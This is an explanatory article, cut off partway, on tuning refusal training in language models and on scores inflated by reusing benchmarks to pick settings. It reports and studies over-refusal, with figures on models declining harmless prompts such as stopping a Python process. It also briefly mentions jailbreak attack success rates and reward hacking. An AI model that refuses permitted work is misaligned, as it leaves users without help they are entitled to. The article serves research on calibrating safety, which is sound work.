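# Tuning the balance between safety and helpfulness in refusal training, and the risk of overfitting to benchmarks

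## Refusal training, its settings and its scores

Refusal training is fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Developers do it after pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to continue text, and usually together with the training that makes the model a helpful assistant. As a side effect, the model also begins to decline some harmless requests, mostly ones that share wording or subject matter with harmful ones. Researchers call this over-refusal, and sometimes false refusal or exaggerated safety.

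Developers balance safety and helpfulness with a few numerical settings, which they often choose by comparing scores on benchmarks (published sets of test prompts). Many of these benchmarks are not split into separate sets for tuning and testing, so developers can easily use the same prompts to choose the settings and to report the results. How badly this distorts the results depends on what the settings do and what the benchmarks contain.

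### How a model learns to refuse

A harmless prompt can closely resemble a harmful one. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a request about how to kill a person and another about how to kill a Python process, meaning to stop a running program. A well-calibrated model refuses the first and answers the second.

In supervised fine-tuning, a person or another model writes the right answer in advance. The training set pairs the question about killing a person with a refusal, and training minimises −log p(answer | prompt), so each update raises the probability that the model gives to that refusal. The written refusal often has two parts, a stock phrase declining to help and a rationale that explains why. In *Refuse without Refusal*, training on the rationales alone gave fewer false refusals at a comparable level of safety. The paper's explanation is that the stock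 phrase leads the model to rely on superficial cues, which in the running example would be the word "kill".

Training on preference pairs uses two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. The refusal is the better answer to the question about the person, while the instructions are the better answer to the Python question. A widely used method, direct preference optimisation, minimises −log σ(β × (a − b)). Here a is the rise in the log-probability of the better answer compared with a frozen copy of the starting model, b is the same quantity for the worse answer, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. A lower value of the constant β lets training move the model further from the frozen copy.

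In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Whoever designs the reward function therefore has to decide how to score refusals. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, gives one example. Refusing a risky prompt scores +3.0 and answering it scores −3.0, while refusing a harmless prompt scores −1.5 and answering it scores +1.5.

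### The settings

Rejection strength is how hard a procedure pushes the model towards refusal. In supervised fine-tuning it may be the number of training steps spent on refusals. In reinforcement learning it is set by the rewards, as the list above shows. Suppose the model cannot tell whether a prompt is harmful, and the probability that it is harmful is p. Refusing earns 6.0 more than answering if the prompt is harmful, and 3.0 less if it is harmless. Refusal therefore brings the higher average reward when 6p exceeds 3(1 − p), which happens when p is above one third. If the two differences were equal, the threshold would be one half. The same scheme also favours refusal on ambiguous prompts, with +2.0 for refusing and +0.5 for answering. This imbalance is deliberate, and a second scheme in the same paper favours answering ambiguous prompts, with −0.2 for refusing and +0.5 for answering.

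Developers can also adjust the strength of refusal after training. Steering methods add a multiple of a "refusal direction" to the model's internal activations while it runs. This leaves the weights unchanged, but someone still has to choose the multiple, called the steering coefficient. For one of its comparisons, *Just Enough Shifts* (2025) uses a steering method called SCANS with a scaling factor of 3.5 and a threshold of 0.75, and estimates the direction from 64 harmful and 64 harmless examples.

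The balance weight is the number that sets how much the safety objective counts against the helpfulness objective. In its simplest form it is the λ in

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × safety loss.

When λ is zero, there is no refusal training. In reinforcement learning, λ multiplies a safety reward instead of a loss. Sometimes the weight is present but has no symbol. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on the sum of three losses: one lowers the probability of a harmful answer, one raises the probability of a fixed refusal sentence, and one is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on general chat data. Each loss has a coefficient of one, which is also a choice of balance weight. Equal coefficients need not give the losses equal influence, since the losses can differ in size. The balance weight also overlaps with rejection strength, because showing the model every refusal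 example twice has roughly the same effect as doubling λ.

The remaining setting is the canary proportion, the share of training prompts that are canary prompts. A canary prompt is a harmless prompt that looks harmful. Developers pair it with a helpful answer so that training penalizes blanket refusal. The Python question, paired with an explanation of how to stop a process, is an example. If 100 of 1,000 training prompts are canary prompts, the canary proportion is 10%. The developer sets it when assembling the data, before training starts.

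*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the model's own responses as the helpful answers to such prompts. The model answers each harmless request written in the style of a jailbreak (a prompt built to get round a model's safeguards) four times, and the procedure keeps the prompt if at least one answer is not a refusal. That answer becomes the training target. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, and the procedure kept 91% of the prompts. If refusals fell at random, the model would refuse all four times on only about one prompt in a thousand. It did so on 9%, which means that refusals concentrate on particular prompts. The dropped prompts are probably the ones for which a helpful example would have taught the model most.

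Few papers use the word "canary" in this sense. More common terms are "borderline", "adversarially benign" and "pseudo-harmful", the last of which is used in *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models* (2024), the paper that introduced the PHTest test set. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) uses the term "over-refusal data" and includes grey-area prompts as well as harmless ones. This matters because a helpful answer to a grey-area prompt also teaches the model where to draw the line between answering and refusing. "Canary" has two other meanings in machine learning. In benchmark files, it is a unique marker string that lets people check later whether a model trained on the file, and *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) applies a similar idea to private documents. It can also mean a test item built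 to expose cheating. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes one whose reference answer is deliberately wrong, so a match suggests that the system has seen the answer key.

### Two error rates

Harmful compliance means answering a harmful request. Many papers report its rate as the attack success rate, the percentage of attack prompts that make the model produce the harmful behaviour. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test prompts that the model declines. Both rates depend on a scorer, which labels each response as a refusal or as harmful. The scorer may be a list of phrases such as "I cannot", a trained classifier, or a second language model with written instructions, and the choice can change the rates.

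Neither rate means much alone. A model that refuses everything has a perfect harmful compliance rate of zero but an over-refusal rate of 100%. Röttger and colleagues describe such a model as "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". A model that answers everything has the opposite scores. Their 2023 results come close to both extremes. Llama 2, Meta's open model of that year, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), fully refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts but also 38% of the safe ones. An early Mistral model without safety instructions fully refused 0.8% of the safe prompts and only 23.5% of the unsafe ones. A developer who tuned on the unsafe prompts alone would have preferred Llama 2 without noticing how many safe prompts it refused.

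### Training, validation and test sets

Machine-learning developers divide examples into three sets. They use the training set to change the model's weights and the validation set to choose settings. For example, a developer might train ten models, each with a different canary proportion, compare them on the validation set and keep one. The developer then reports that model's score on the test set, which played no part in the choice. A held-out set is any set of examples that the developer has used neither for training nor for choosing settings, so a test set is no longer held-out once someone has used it to pick the best of the ten models.

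Test prompts can influence a model without appearing in its training data. According to Wahi, the ways this can happen include choosing which saved copy of the model to keep and analysts' repeated decisions. He adds that even a single aggregate score carries information if it keeps influencing selection or stopping. His remedy is a final evaluation set that stays untouched during development.

Without such a set, two things can inflate a score. One is selection bias, which comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores. The chosen model may be no better than the others, and its gain should disappear on new prompts of the same kind. The other is benchmark-specific fit, a real improvement on one benchmark's kind of prompt that does not carry over to other prompts. A model might learn that "kill" is harmless next to the name of a program, do well on every new prompt of that type, and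 still refuse a nurse's question about lethal doses. A validation split drawn from the same benchmark guards against selection bias but does little against benchmark-specific fit. To guard against that, the developer needs prompts from another source.

The method in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) trains on the 250 safe prompts of XSTest, so the paper labels its XSTest result "in-distribution" and also reports results on other over-refusal benchmarks.

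### The benchmarks that recur

XSTest set the pattern in 2023. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games and historical events. They then made small edits to these to produce 200 unsafe contrasts. Every prompt is a one-sentence question in English. They caution that although failure on a prompt type demonstrates a weakness, success does not necessarily demonstrate a general strength. The suite also became outdated quickly. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) notes that Llama-3-70b could already answer nearly all the safe prompts properly.

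To make OR-Bench larger than handwritten benchmarks, Cui and colleagues had a language model generate toxic prompts in ten categories and rewrite each into five harmless-looking versions. They kept the versions that a majority of three other models judged safe. The benchmark has 80,000 prompts for measuring over-refusal, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused. It also has 600 toxic prompts to identify models that answer indiscriminately. Scores on the full set and the hard subset differ widely. Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, refused 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the hard subset.

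The filter also lets some toxic prompts through. The authors calculate that if one candidate in ten were toxic, about 1.8% of the prompts that passed would be toxic, and they estimate that the real share of toxic candidates is below one in ten. The hard subset may contain a higher share of toxic prompts than the full set, because it collects prompts that several models refused, and several models are likely to refuse a truly toxic prompt.

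HarmBench, from 2024, measures how often automated attacks succeed in eliciting harmful behaviours from a model. It contains 510 such behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that involve images. It has no harmless prompts, so developers cannot use it to check for over-refusal. It is the only one of the four recurring benchmarks with an official validation split, which assigns 100 behaviours to validation and 410 to testing. Mazeika and colleagues forbid tuning on the test behaviours or on any that are semantically identical to them.

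Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *FalseReject* that earlier over-refusal sets, including XSTest and OR-Bench, contain only test prompts. Their dataset has about 16,000 harmless but toxic-looking prompts in 44 categories, with 15,000 for training and 1,100 human-checked ones for testing. One language model writes the prompts and another challenges them, and a prompt is kept only if at least one model in a panel refuses it. The average refusal rate on FalseReject was 40.46%, compared with 12.10% on XSTest and 6.20% on OR-Bench for the same models. Developers can set aside some of the training prompts as a validation set.

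| Benchmark | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | Parts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 200 | Test prompts only |
| OR-Bench | 80,000, about 1,000 of them hard | 600 | Test prompts only |
| HarmBench | None | 510 | Validation (100) and test (410) |
| FalseReject | About 16,000 | None | Training (15,000) and test (1,100) |

Later work has mostly built on these sets. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, used prompts from OR-Bench and two other collections to make about 10,000 prompts in clusters of paraphrases. The clusters are meant to find models that accept one wording of a request and refuse another, which an overall refusal rate cannot show. Other papers use the older sets directly. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) measures over-refusal on the 1,000 hard prompts of OR-Bench, scored by a trained classifier. *Synthetic Persona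 Pretraining* (2026) averages over 962 manually filtered OR-Bench prompts and 214 safe prompts from XSTest, scored by a language model. An over-refusal rate "on XSTest" may therefore be based on 250 prompts in one paper and 214 in another.

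## Why one setting moves both safety and helpfulness

Developers raise the balance weight λ to get more refusals of harmful prompts, and they usually get more refusals of harmless ones as well. To see why, write the combined loss from the previous section as

L(θ) = H(θ) + λ × S(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights, H for the helpfulness loss and S for the refusal loss on harmful prompts. Some developers put the weight on the helpfulness loss instead. The sum S + w × H has its minimum at the same θ as the formula above when λ = 1/w, so raising w has the effect of lowering λ.

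The safety and helpfulness losses depend on the same weights, so a training step that lowers the safety loss S also changes how the model responds to harmless prompts. Both losses would still be small for a model that refused every harmful prompt and answered every harmless one.

### How a step on one prompt changes another

In the earlier example, one question is about killing a person and the other is about killing a Python process. Let g be the gradient of the refusal loss on the harmful question. It lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η subtracts ηλg from the weights.

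This step affects the Python question even if that question is not in the training data. Let u be the gradient of −log p(refusal | Python question). A small step changes any function of the weights by roughly the dot product of the function's gradient and the step. The gradient of log p(refusal | Python question) is −u and the step is −ηλg, so the minus signs cancel:

change in log p(refusal | Python question) ≈ ηλ (u · g).

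The dot product u · g is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions and zero when they are at right angles. If it is positive, the model becomes more likely to refuse the Python question even though every training label is correct, and doubling λ doubles this effect.

The same step might also make the helpful answer more likely, so the comparison between the two answers matters more than either probability. Let v be the gradient of −log p(helpful answer | Python question), and let the refusal margin be log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer) on that question. Then

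change in refusal margin ≈ ηλ (u − v) · g.

The harmful example pushes the Python question towards refusal when g is more closely aligned with u than with v.

Training on canary prompts counteracts this effect. A step on the Python question with its helpful answer subtracts ηv from the weights and changes the margin by about η(u · v − v · v), which is negative when v · v is the larger term. In a batch with both examples, the two effects add, so the balance weight and the canary proportion act on the same margin. The coupling also works in reverse, so training on a helpful answer to a canary prompt can make the model more willing to answer a similar harmful one.

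### Measurements of the coupling

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* tests this account on three base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The training data consisted of 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals. As training went on, refusals of both toxic and seemingly toxic prompts rose. The two larger models ended with safe responses to more than 90% of toxic prompts, but refusal rates on seemingly toxic prompts went above 20%. In the smallest model, the probability of a refusal phrase reached about 10% even for a request to describe how a hurricane forms, though this was only one prompt and the larger models showed only minor changes on it.

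The paper measures coupling with a quantity closely related to u · g. For each pair of prompts, it takes the gradients of the model's scores for the first token of its answer to each prompt and collects their dot products in a matrix, called the empirical neural tangent kernel. The larger the values in this matrix, the more a training step on one prompt changes the model's scores on the other. Across 25 toxic and 25 seemingly toxic prompts, the coupling between the two kinds was high and stayed roughly constant during training.

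However, the size of a matrix shows only how strongly training on a toxic prompt affects a seemingly toxic one, not whether it makes refusal more or less likely. Only the rise in refusals on both kinds of prompt suggests that it makes refusal more likely. The training data also contained no canary prompts, and including them might weaken the coupling.

The paper's method, DCR, adds a short stage before refusal training, in which a contrastive loss pushes apart the model's middle-layer activations for toxic and seemingly toxic prompts. A proposition is meant to guarantee that this reduces the coupling, but the printed proof has a gap. It shows that the coupling term and the similarity of the activations are both at most a certain average, then concludes that the coupling term is at most the similarity, which does not follow. The evidence for the claim is therefore empirical. The measured coupling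 did fall after the contrastive stage, but the seemingly toxic prompts in that measurement came from XSTest, whose safe prompts were also the training data for the stage.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measures the gradients g, u and v more directly. It finds that gradients from different harmful prompts resemble one another, so they add up over many examples instead of cancelling out. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, ten directions account for 78% of the squared length of these gradients, partly because refusals are worded alike. When the researchers attached the same refusals to harmless prompts, ten directions accounted for 57%, compared with 29% for harmless prompts with helpful answers. This fits the earlier finding in *Refuse without Refusal* that stock refusal phrases contribute to false refusals.

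Chen and colleagues then split (u − v) · g into the part that lies within those ten directions and the remainder. They prove that a small step on harmful prompts raises the refusal margin of a harmless one whenever the first part is positive and larger than the absolute value of the remainder. This condition held for between 70.3% and 83.7% of 200 harmless prompts kept out of training, depending on the model and the training epoch.

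The researchers also took an actual gradient step and compared the change in the margin with the predicted change. The rank correlation was only 0.24 to 0.37, so although the formula predicts pressure towards refusal on most harmless prompts, it is a poor guide to which ones will move furthest. One reason may be that it ignores terms of order η². The test step also used the plain gradient, whereas the models' training used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. The researchers do not claim that coupling is the only cause of over-refusal.

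For about 70% to 76% of the harmless canary prompts, training along the part of v inside the ten directions raises the refusal margin, so some of the update from a helpful example works against its purpose. GOAL, the paper's method, removes this part from the canary gradients, leaves the harmful gradients unchanged, and adds a contrastive loss similar to the one in DCR. Halving the weight on the harmful examples is simpler, but it reduced the share of safe responses on the JailbreakBench test set from 96% to 86%.

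On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average refusal margin on held-out harmless prompts was 0.215 before the new training. Ordinary fine-tuning on 500 examples, 100 of them canary prompts, lowered it to −0.093, and fine-tuning with the coupled part of the gradients removed lowered it to −0.118. The correct examples thus lowered the margin by 0.308, and the removal lowered it by another 0.025. Coupling may make over-refusal harder to train away, but ordinary fine-tuning with canary prompts overcame most of that difficulty in this test.

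### One limit on drift for both kinds of prompt

Reinforcement learning may also link safety and helpfulness. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, because too much drift may lead it to exploit flaws in the reward or lose general abilities. They measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as those probabilities move apart.

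Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, train a model to maximise the sum of a reward on harmful prompts and a reward on harmless prompts, within one KL limit. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. On harmful prompts, it earns one reward for exploring harmful ideas in the reasoning and another for giving a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, it earns a reward for helpfulness. Working through the harmful reading of an ambiguous prompt is meant to help the model judge whether to refuse.

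In the first version, one total reward covered the whole response. The safety of the answers levelled off early, but the reasoning kept becoming more harmful, including on harmless prompts, where the answers also became less helpful. Kim and Kumar attribute this to the shared limit on drift, under which any drift that training used on harmful reasoning was no longer available for harmless prompts. If so, raising the balance weight gives harmful prompts a larger share of the drift that the limit allows.

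This may not be the whole explanation. In a second version, training skipped responses whose answers already had the maximum safety reward. The reasoning then became less harmful, but helpfulness still fell, so runaway reasoning cannot have been the only cause. The experiments also implement the limit as a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, which grows by the same amount for each unit of drift, however far the model has already moved. Drift on harmful prompts therefore does not increase the penalty for drift on harmless prompts, and any link between them has to come through the shared weights, as in the gradient account.

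Varying the limit would help distinguish the two explanations. If harmful and harmless prompts compete for a fixed allowance, a looser limit should ease the trade-off, whereas gradient coupling alone gives no reason to expect this. The paper's comparison changes the rewards but keeps the coefficient fixed, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

The final version, SEAR, rewards the reasoning and the answer separately, and it avoided the fall in helpfulness. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety under attack and compliance with harmless prompts, compared with 0.892 for a model trained only on the safety of its answers. This measure is the quadratic mean of the two rates, so it penalises imbalance only lightly, and a model that refused everything would still score 0.707.

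### A threshold example

A simple example helps distinguish a change in the balance between safety and helpfulness from a real improvement. Suppose a language model gives each prompt a single score for perceived harm and refuses when the score is above a threshold. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless prompts and 2 for harmful ones. The distributions overlap, so every threshold produces some errors.

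The balance weight λ determines the threshold t. Suppose the developer minimises the over-refusal rate plus λ times the harmful compliance rate. At the best threshold, a small shift lowers one term by as much as it raises the other, which happens when the density of harmless prompts at t equals λ times the density of harmful ones. For these two distributions, the ratio of the harmless density to the harmful density is e^(2 − 2t), so t = 1 − ½ ln λ.

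| Distance between means | Balance weight λ | Threshold | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.72 | 0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 93.3% | 6.7% |

With the means 2 apart, changing λ moves the model along a fixed trade-off curve. As the threshold falls, the same gain in safety requires refusing more harmless requests. Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 1 raises the refusal rate by 15.0 percentage points on harmful requests and 9.2 points on harmless ones. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the rate by only 9.2 points on harmful requests and by 15.0 points on harmless ones.

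Moving the means from 2 apart to 3 apart improves the curve itself. The model can then refuse 93.3% of harmful prompts while refusing 6.7% of harmless ones, down from 30.9%. Changing λ alone could not achieve this.

A lower over-refusal rate alone could come from a higher threshold, so to show that a method improves the curve, researchers need to compare models at equal safety or show that both error rates fall. DCR passes this test on Llama-3-8B. DCR and a baseline that added the same XSTest prompts to ordinary fine-tuning both produced safe responses to 91% of toxic prompts, but DCR refused 15% of OR-Bench prompts while the baseline refused 41%. However, accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science question set, fell from 45% to 39%.

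GOAL gives a similar result on Llama-2-13B-Chat. After GOAL training, the model refused 27% of held-out prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset, compared with 41% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. The two methods had identical scores on each safety test.

It is less clear whether the model already contains the information needed to separate the prompts. Chen and colleagues plot the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat and find that harmful and over-refused prompts are distinguishable at layer 13 of 32 but increasingly mixed in deeper layers. However, their plot is two-dimensional, and such a plot can hide a separation in other dimensions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* sorts activations into two clusters and matches at most 76% of prompts to the right class at any layer, but the clustering does not use the labels, and a classifier trained on them might do better.

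### Where a single dimension is not enough

Two steering methods each raised compliance on one over-refusal benchmark and lowered it on another. On Gemma-7B-it, Chen and colleagues found that SCANS lowered compliance on XSTest from 70% to 56% but raised it on the hard subset of OR-Bench from 62% to 70%. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports the opposite pattern for a method called Surgical on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with compliance rising from 73% to 81% on XSTest and falling from 72% to 54% on OR-Bench. This reversal appears with two of the paper's three scorers. If perceived harm were one number and a method only moved the threshold for refusal, compliance would rise or fall on every over-refusal benchmark together, so the prompts in these two benchmarks must trigger refusals for partly different reasons.

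Even for the same model, the distance between the means depends on the benchmark. After ordinary refusal training, Llama-3-8B gave safe responses to 93% of toxic prompts and complied with 59% of prompts on OR-Bench, 79% on XSTest and 94% on CoCoNot, another over-refusal benchmark. If the distributions are normal and safe responses count as refusals, the distances are about 1.7, 2.3 and 3.0. A developer who chose λ on CoCoNot would see a much gentler trade-off than one who chose it on OR-Bench.

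The gradients also vary along more than one dimension. Chen and colleagues compared removing ten harmful directions from the canary gradients with removing only the average harmful direction. Average compliance on five benchmarks was 85.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, 86.2% with one direction removed and 87.4% with ten removed, so removing the single direction achieved little more than a third of the gain.

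Finally, a model can answer a prompt without refusing and still give little help. Human annotators judged how Llama-2-7B-Chat responded to 200 harmless prompts after GOAL training. They rated 10% of the responses as refusals and 76% as both helpful and correct. The remaining 14% were unhelpful, incorrect or both, but they count as successes in an over-refusal rate because they weren't refusals.

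## How choosing the best score inflates it

The threshold example treated both error rates as known. In practice, a developer estimates them from a few hundred prompts, and each estimate depends partly on which prompts happen to be in the benchmark. Reporting the best score among many configurations (combinations of settings, each giving one trained model) therefore produces a selection bias that auction theorists call the winner's curse.

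### The best of 108 configurations

Suppose a developer trains 108 configurations, the size of one real sweep in the refusal literature, and scores each on 250 harmless prompts. Suppose also that every configuration has a true over-refusal rate of 10%, meaning its rate over an unlimited supply of prompts of the same kind. The standard error of one score is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 250) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. A typical configuration refuses 25 of the 250 prompts, give or take about five.

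If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of 108 scores lies on average 2.53 standard errors below the true rate. That is 4.8 points, so the developer can expect to report an over-refusal rate near 5.2%. An exact binomial calculation gives 5.5%, because its lower tail is slightly thinner than the normal curve's. The reported rate is about half the true one, even though no configuration is better than any other.

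The errors are not independent, however, because all 108 configurations answer the same prompts. If the benchmark happens to contain many easy prompts, every score improves together, which has no effect on which configuration wins. Only the part of the error that differs between configurations can affect the choice. When every pair of scores has correlation ρ, that part has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ) standard errors, and the expected gap becomes

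gap ≈ m(k) × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − ρ),

where k is the number of configurations, n the number of prompts, p the true rate, and m(k) the expected maximum of k independent standard normal values. With ρ = 0.75 the last factor is one half. The gap falls to 2.4 points and the expected report rises to about 7.6%.

A correlation of 0.75 means that two configurations that each refuse 10% of the prompts differ on only 4.5% of them, or about 11 prompts in 250. Image classifiers offer a rough comparison. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured how often pairs of models were both right or both wrong on the same image. For 66 models on ImageNet, a large image benchmark, the average was 85%, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. For 20 networks from an automated architecture search on a smaller benchmark, it was 97.5%, at an average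 accuracy of 96.8%. Both results imply a correlation of about 0.6, which would make the gap in the example 3.0 points. Configurations that differ only in a loss weight may be more correlated than that, but randomly sampling the models' answers would add noise they don't share, which would lower the correlation.

| Configurations compared | Gap with 250 prompts, independent errors | Gap with 250 prompts, correlation 0.75 | Gap with 1,000 prompts, correlation 0.75 |
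|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |
| 10 | 2.9 points | 1.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 108 | 4.8 points | 2.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 1,000 | 6.2 points | 3.1 points | 1.5 points |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few comparisons. Going from two configurations to ten adds more than going from 108 to 1,000. Halving the inflation takes four times as many prompts. The same √(1 − ρ) factor appears without assuming normally distributed scores, in a bound from *Maximizing the expected range from dependent observations under mean-variance information* (2014) that holds for any two scores with equal means and variances.

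Inflation is worst when the true rates are equal, because the winner's error can never exceed the largest error in the group and equals it only when luck alone decides the winner. If the true rates instead vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and the correlation stays at 0.75, the winner would score about 4.6% and have a true rate of about 5.7%. The developer would have found a much better configuration and overstated its performance by only 1.1 points. Choosing the configuration with the lowest score is still sensible, but reporting that score as an estimate of its performance is a mistake.

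A developer can estimate the gap from data it already has. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) do this for public leaderboards in *SOTA or Luck?*. They repeatedly draw a smaller sample of the benchmark's tasks, with replacement, and rank the models again on each sample. They record how far each sample's winner scores above its own result on the full benchmark, average these excesses, and scale the average down to the full benchmark's size. For 250 prompts, their rule would draw 143 at a time. Every model is scored on the same tasks in each sample, so the procedure accounts for the correlation between models' scores without a guess at its size.

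To check the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked models on one half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other. Over 14 benchmarks, the top score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and 0.73 after it. On the full benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 points on one with 988 tasks to 3.86 points on one with 50. The leaderboards compare finished models, not settings, but picking the highest score inflates it in the same way. The correction can be too large when the true differences are about the same size as the noise, and it does not account for adaptive choice.

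### A guarantee for every score at once

The calculation above gives the average error of the winner. A developer might instead want a limit that all 108 errors are likely to respect. The usual tool is the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, combine it with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of values between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value:

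P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, with k = 108 and n = 250, gives ε = 0.129, so with 95% confidence no score is off by more than about 12.9 points. If the true rate is 10%, that range extends below zero, so the bound doesn't limit how much better than the true rate a score can look.

The limit is loose partly because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any true rate, including 50%, where the standard error would be 3.2 points instead of 1.9. With the normal approximation and the 1.9-point standard error, the limit for all 108 scores drops to about 6.6 points.

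Another reason is that the union bound counts overlapping failures separately. If two configurations respond the same way to nearly every prompt, an unlucky set of prompts distorts both scores at once, but the bound adds the two probabilities as if the errors never happened together. Mania and colleagues use this observation to derive a tighter bound. If one model's score is close to its true rate, the score of a second model with a similar true rate and almost identical mistakes is unlikely to be far from its own true rate. With ImageNet's 50,000 images, the ordinary bound allows 257,397 models to be tested with every measured accuracy within one point of the true value, at 95% confidence. Taking the models' measured similarity into account allows about four times as many.

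### Choosing on safety and over-refusal together

Refusal tuning involves two scores, and using both to choose a configuration can bias both. A common rule is to set a safety limit and take the configuration with the lowest over-refusal rate among those that meet it. Suppose each of the 108 configurations also has a true harmful compliance rate of 10%, and each is tested on 200 harmful prompts against a limit of 8%. None truly meets the limit, but if the errors are independent, about 22 will pass, because a model with a true rate of 10% gives 16 or fewer harmful answers (8%) about a fifth of the time.

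The configurations that pass have an average measured harmful compliance rate of 7.1%, and the lowest over-refusal rate among them is about 6.4%. The developer reports these figures for a model whose true rates are both 10%. The limit reduces the bias in the over-refusal score because fewer candidates remain, but it introduces a bias of nearly three points in the safety score. If the configurations' scores are correlated, the gap between the measured and true over-refusal rates shrinks as before, but the configurations tend to pass or fail together, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the harmful prompts happen to be easy.

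The trade-off between the two error rates makes this worse. When the developer looks for the lowest over-refusal rate, the strongest candidates are slightly too permissive configurations that passed the harmful compliance limit by luck. A configuration with a true harmful compliance rate of 11% passes the 8% limit about one time in ten. If the sweep includes ten such configurations and their measurement errors are independent, at least one passes about two times in three, and it may then have a lower over-refusal rate than every configuration that is safe enough.

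Minimising the sum of the two rates avoids the cut-off, but the best score is still biased. In the equal-rates example, with independent errors, the best sum would be about 7.2 points too low. The harmful compliance rate would account for more of this than the over-refusal rate (4.0 points against 3.2), because the set of harmful prompts is smaller and its score is therefore noisier.

### When each result guides the next try

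So far the developer has chosen all 108 configurations before seeing any scores. In practice, developers often use the scores from one configuration to choose the next. For example, a developer might try a balance weight of 1, see too many refusals, try 0.5, and then change the canary proportion. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, point out that standard statistical theory assumes the analyst chose every hypothesis before gathering the data. Adaptive data analysis is the study of what happens when that assumption fails.

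The union bound fails here because it covers only the configurations on a fixed list. With 250 prompts, a score can take 251 values, so the third configuration may depend on any of 251 × 251 = 63,001 pairs of earlier scores. A bound would have to cover every configuration the developer might have tried, and that number multiplies with each round. In the worst case, as Mania and colleagues note, the error after k tries can grow in proportion to √(k/n), but only to √(log k / n) for a fixed list. Going from 10 tries to 1,000 multiplies the first by ten and the second by about 1.7.

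A simulation in *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) comes close to this worst case. The researchers generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Their simulated analyst picked the 500 attributes most correlated with the label in the training data, then kept those whose correlations were large enough on both sets and had the same sign. The analyst combined these into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the same held-out set. Picking the best of 10,000 random guessers would have given about 52%. The rest of the inflation came from combining many weak chance correlations that had already been checked against the held-out data.

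Ordinary tuning rarely extracts so much from a test set. A developer who only asks whether the latest configuration beats the previous best learns little from each try, and Blum and Hardt suggest that this explains why reused test sets often remain useful. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) also found that inflation was real but often small. Automated loops may be more prone to inflation. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep those that score well on a fixed selection set. After 19 rounds, the systems' estimates of their own gains were too high by an average of 10.8 points with the smallest selection set and 1.8 points with the largest.

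### The reusable holdout

In 2015, researchers proposed two ways to reuse test data safely when developers use earlier scores to choose what to test next. Both limit what the developer learns from each score.

Dwork and colleagues call their algorithm Thresholdout. It needs an open set, which the developer may inspect freely, and a held-out set that only the algorithm can read. Here is how it would work for over-refusal.

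1. The developer sets a tolerance, such as 4 percentage points, and a budget B. The algorithm adds random noise to the tolerance.
2. For each new configuration, the algorithm computes the over-refusal rate on both sets.
3. It adds fresh noise to the comparison. If the two rates differ by less than the noisy tolerance, it returns the rate on the open set, and the developer learns only that the held-out rate is close.
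4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out rate with noise added, redraws the noise in the tolerance and reduces B by one.
5. When B reaches zero, it stops answering.

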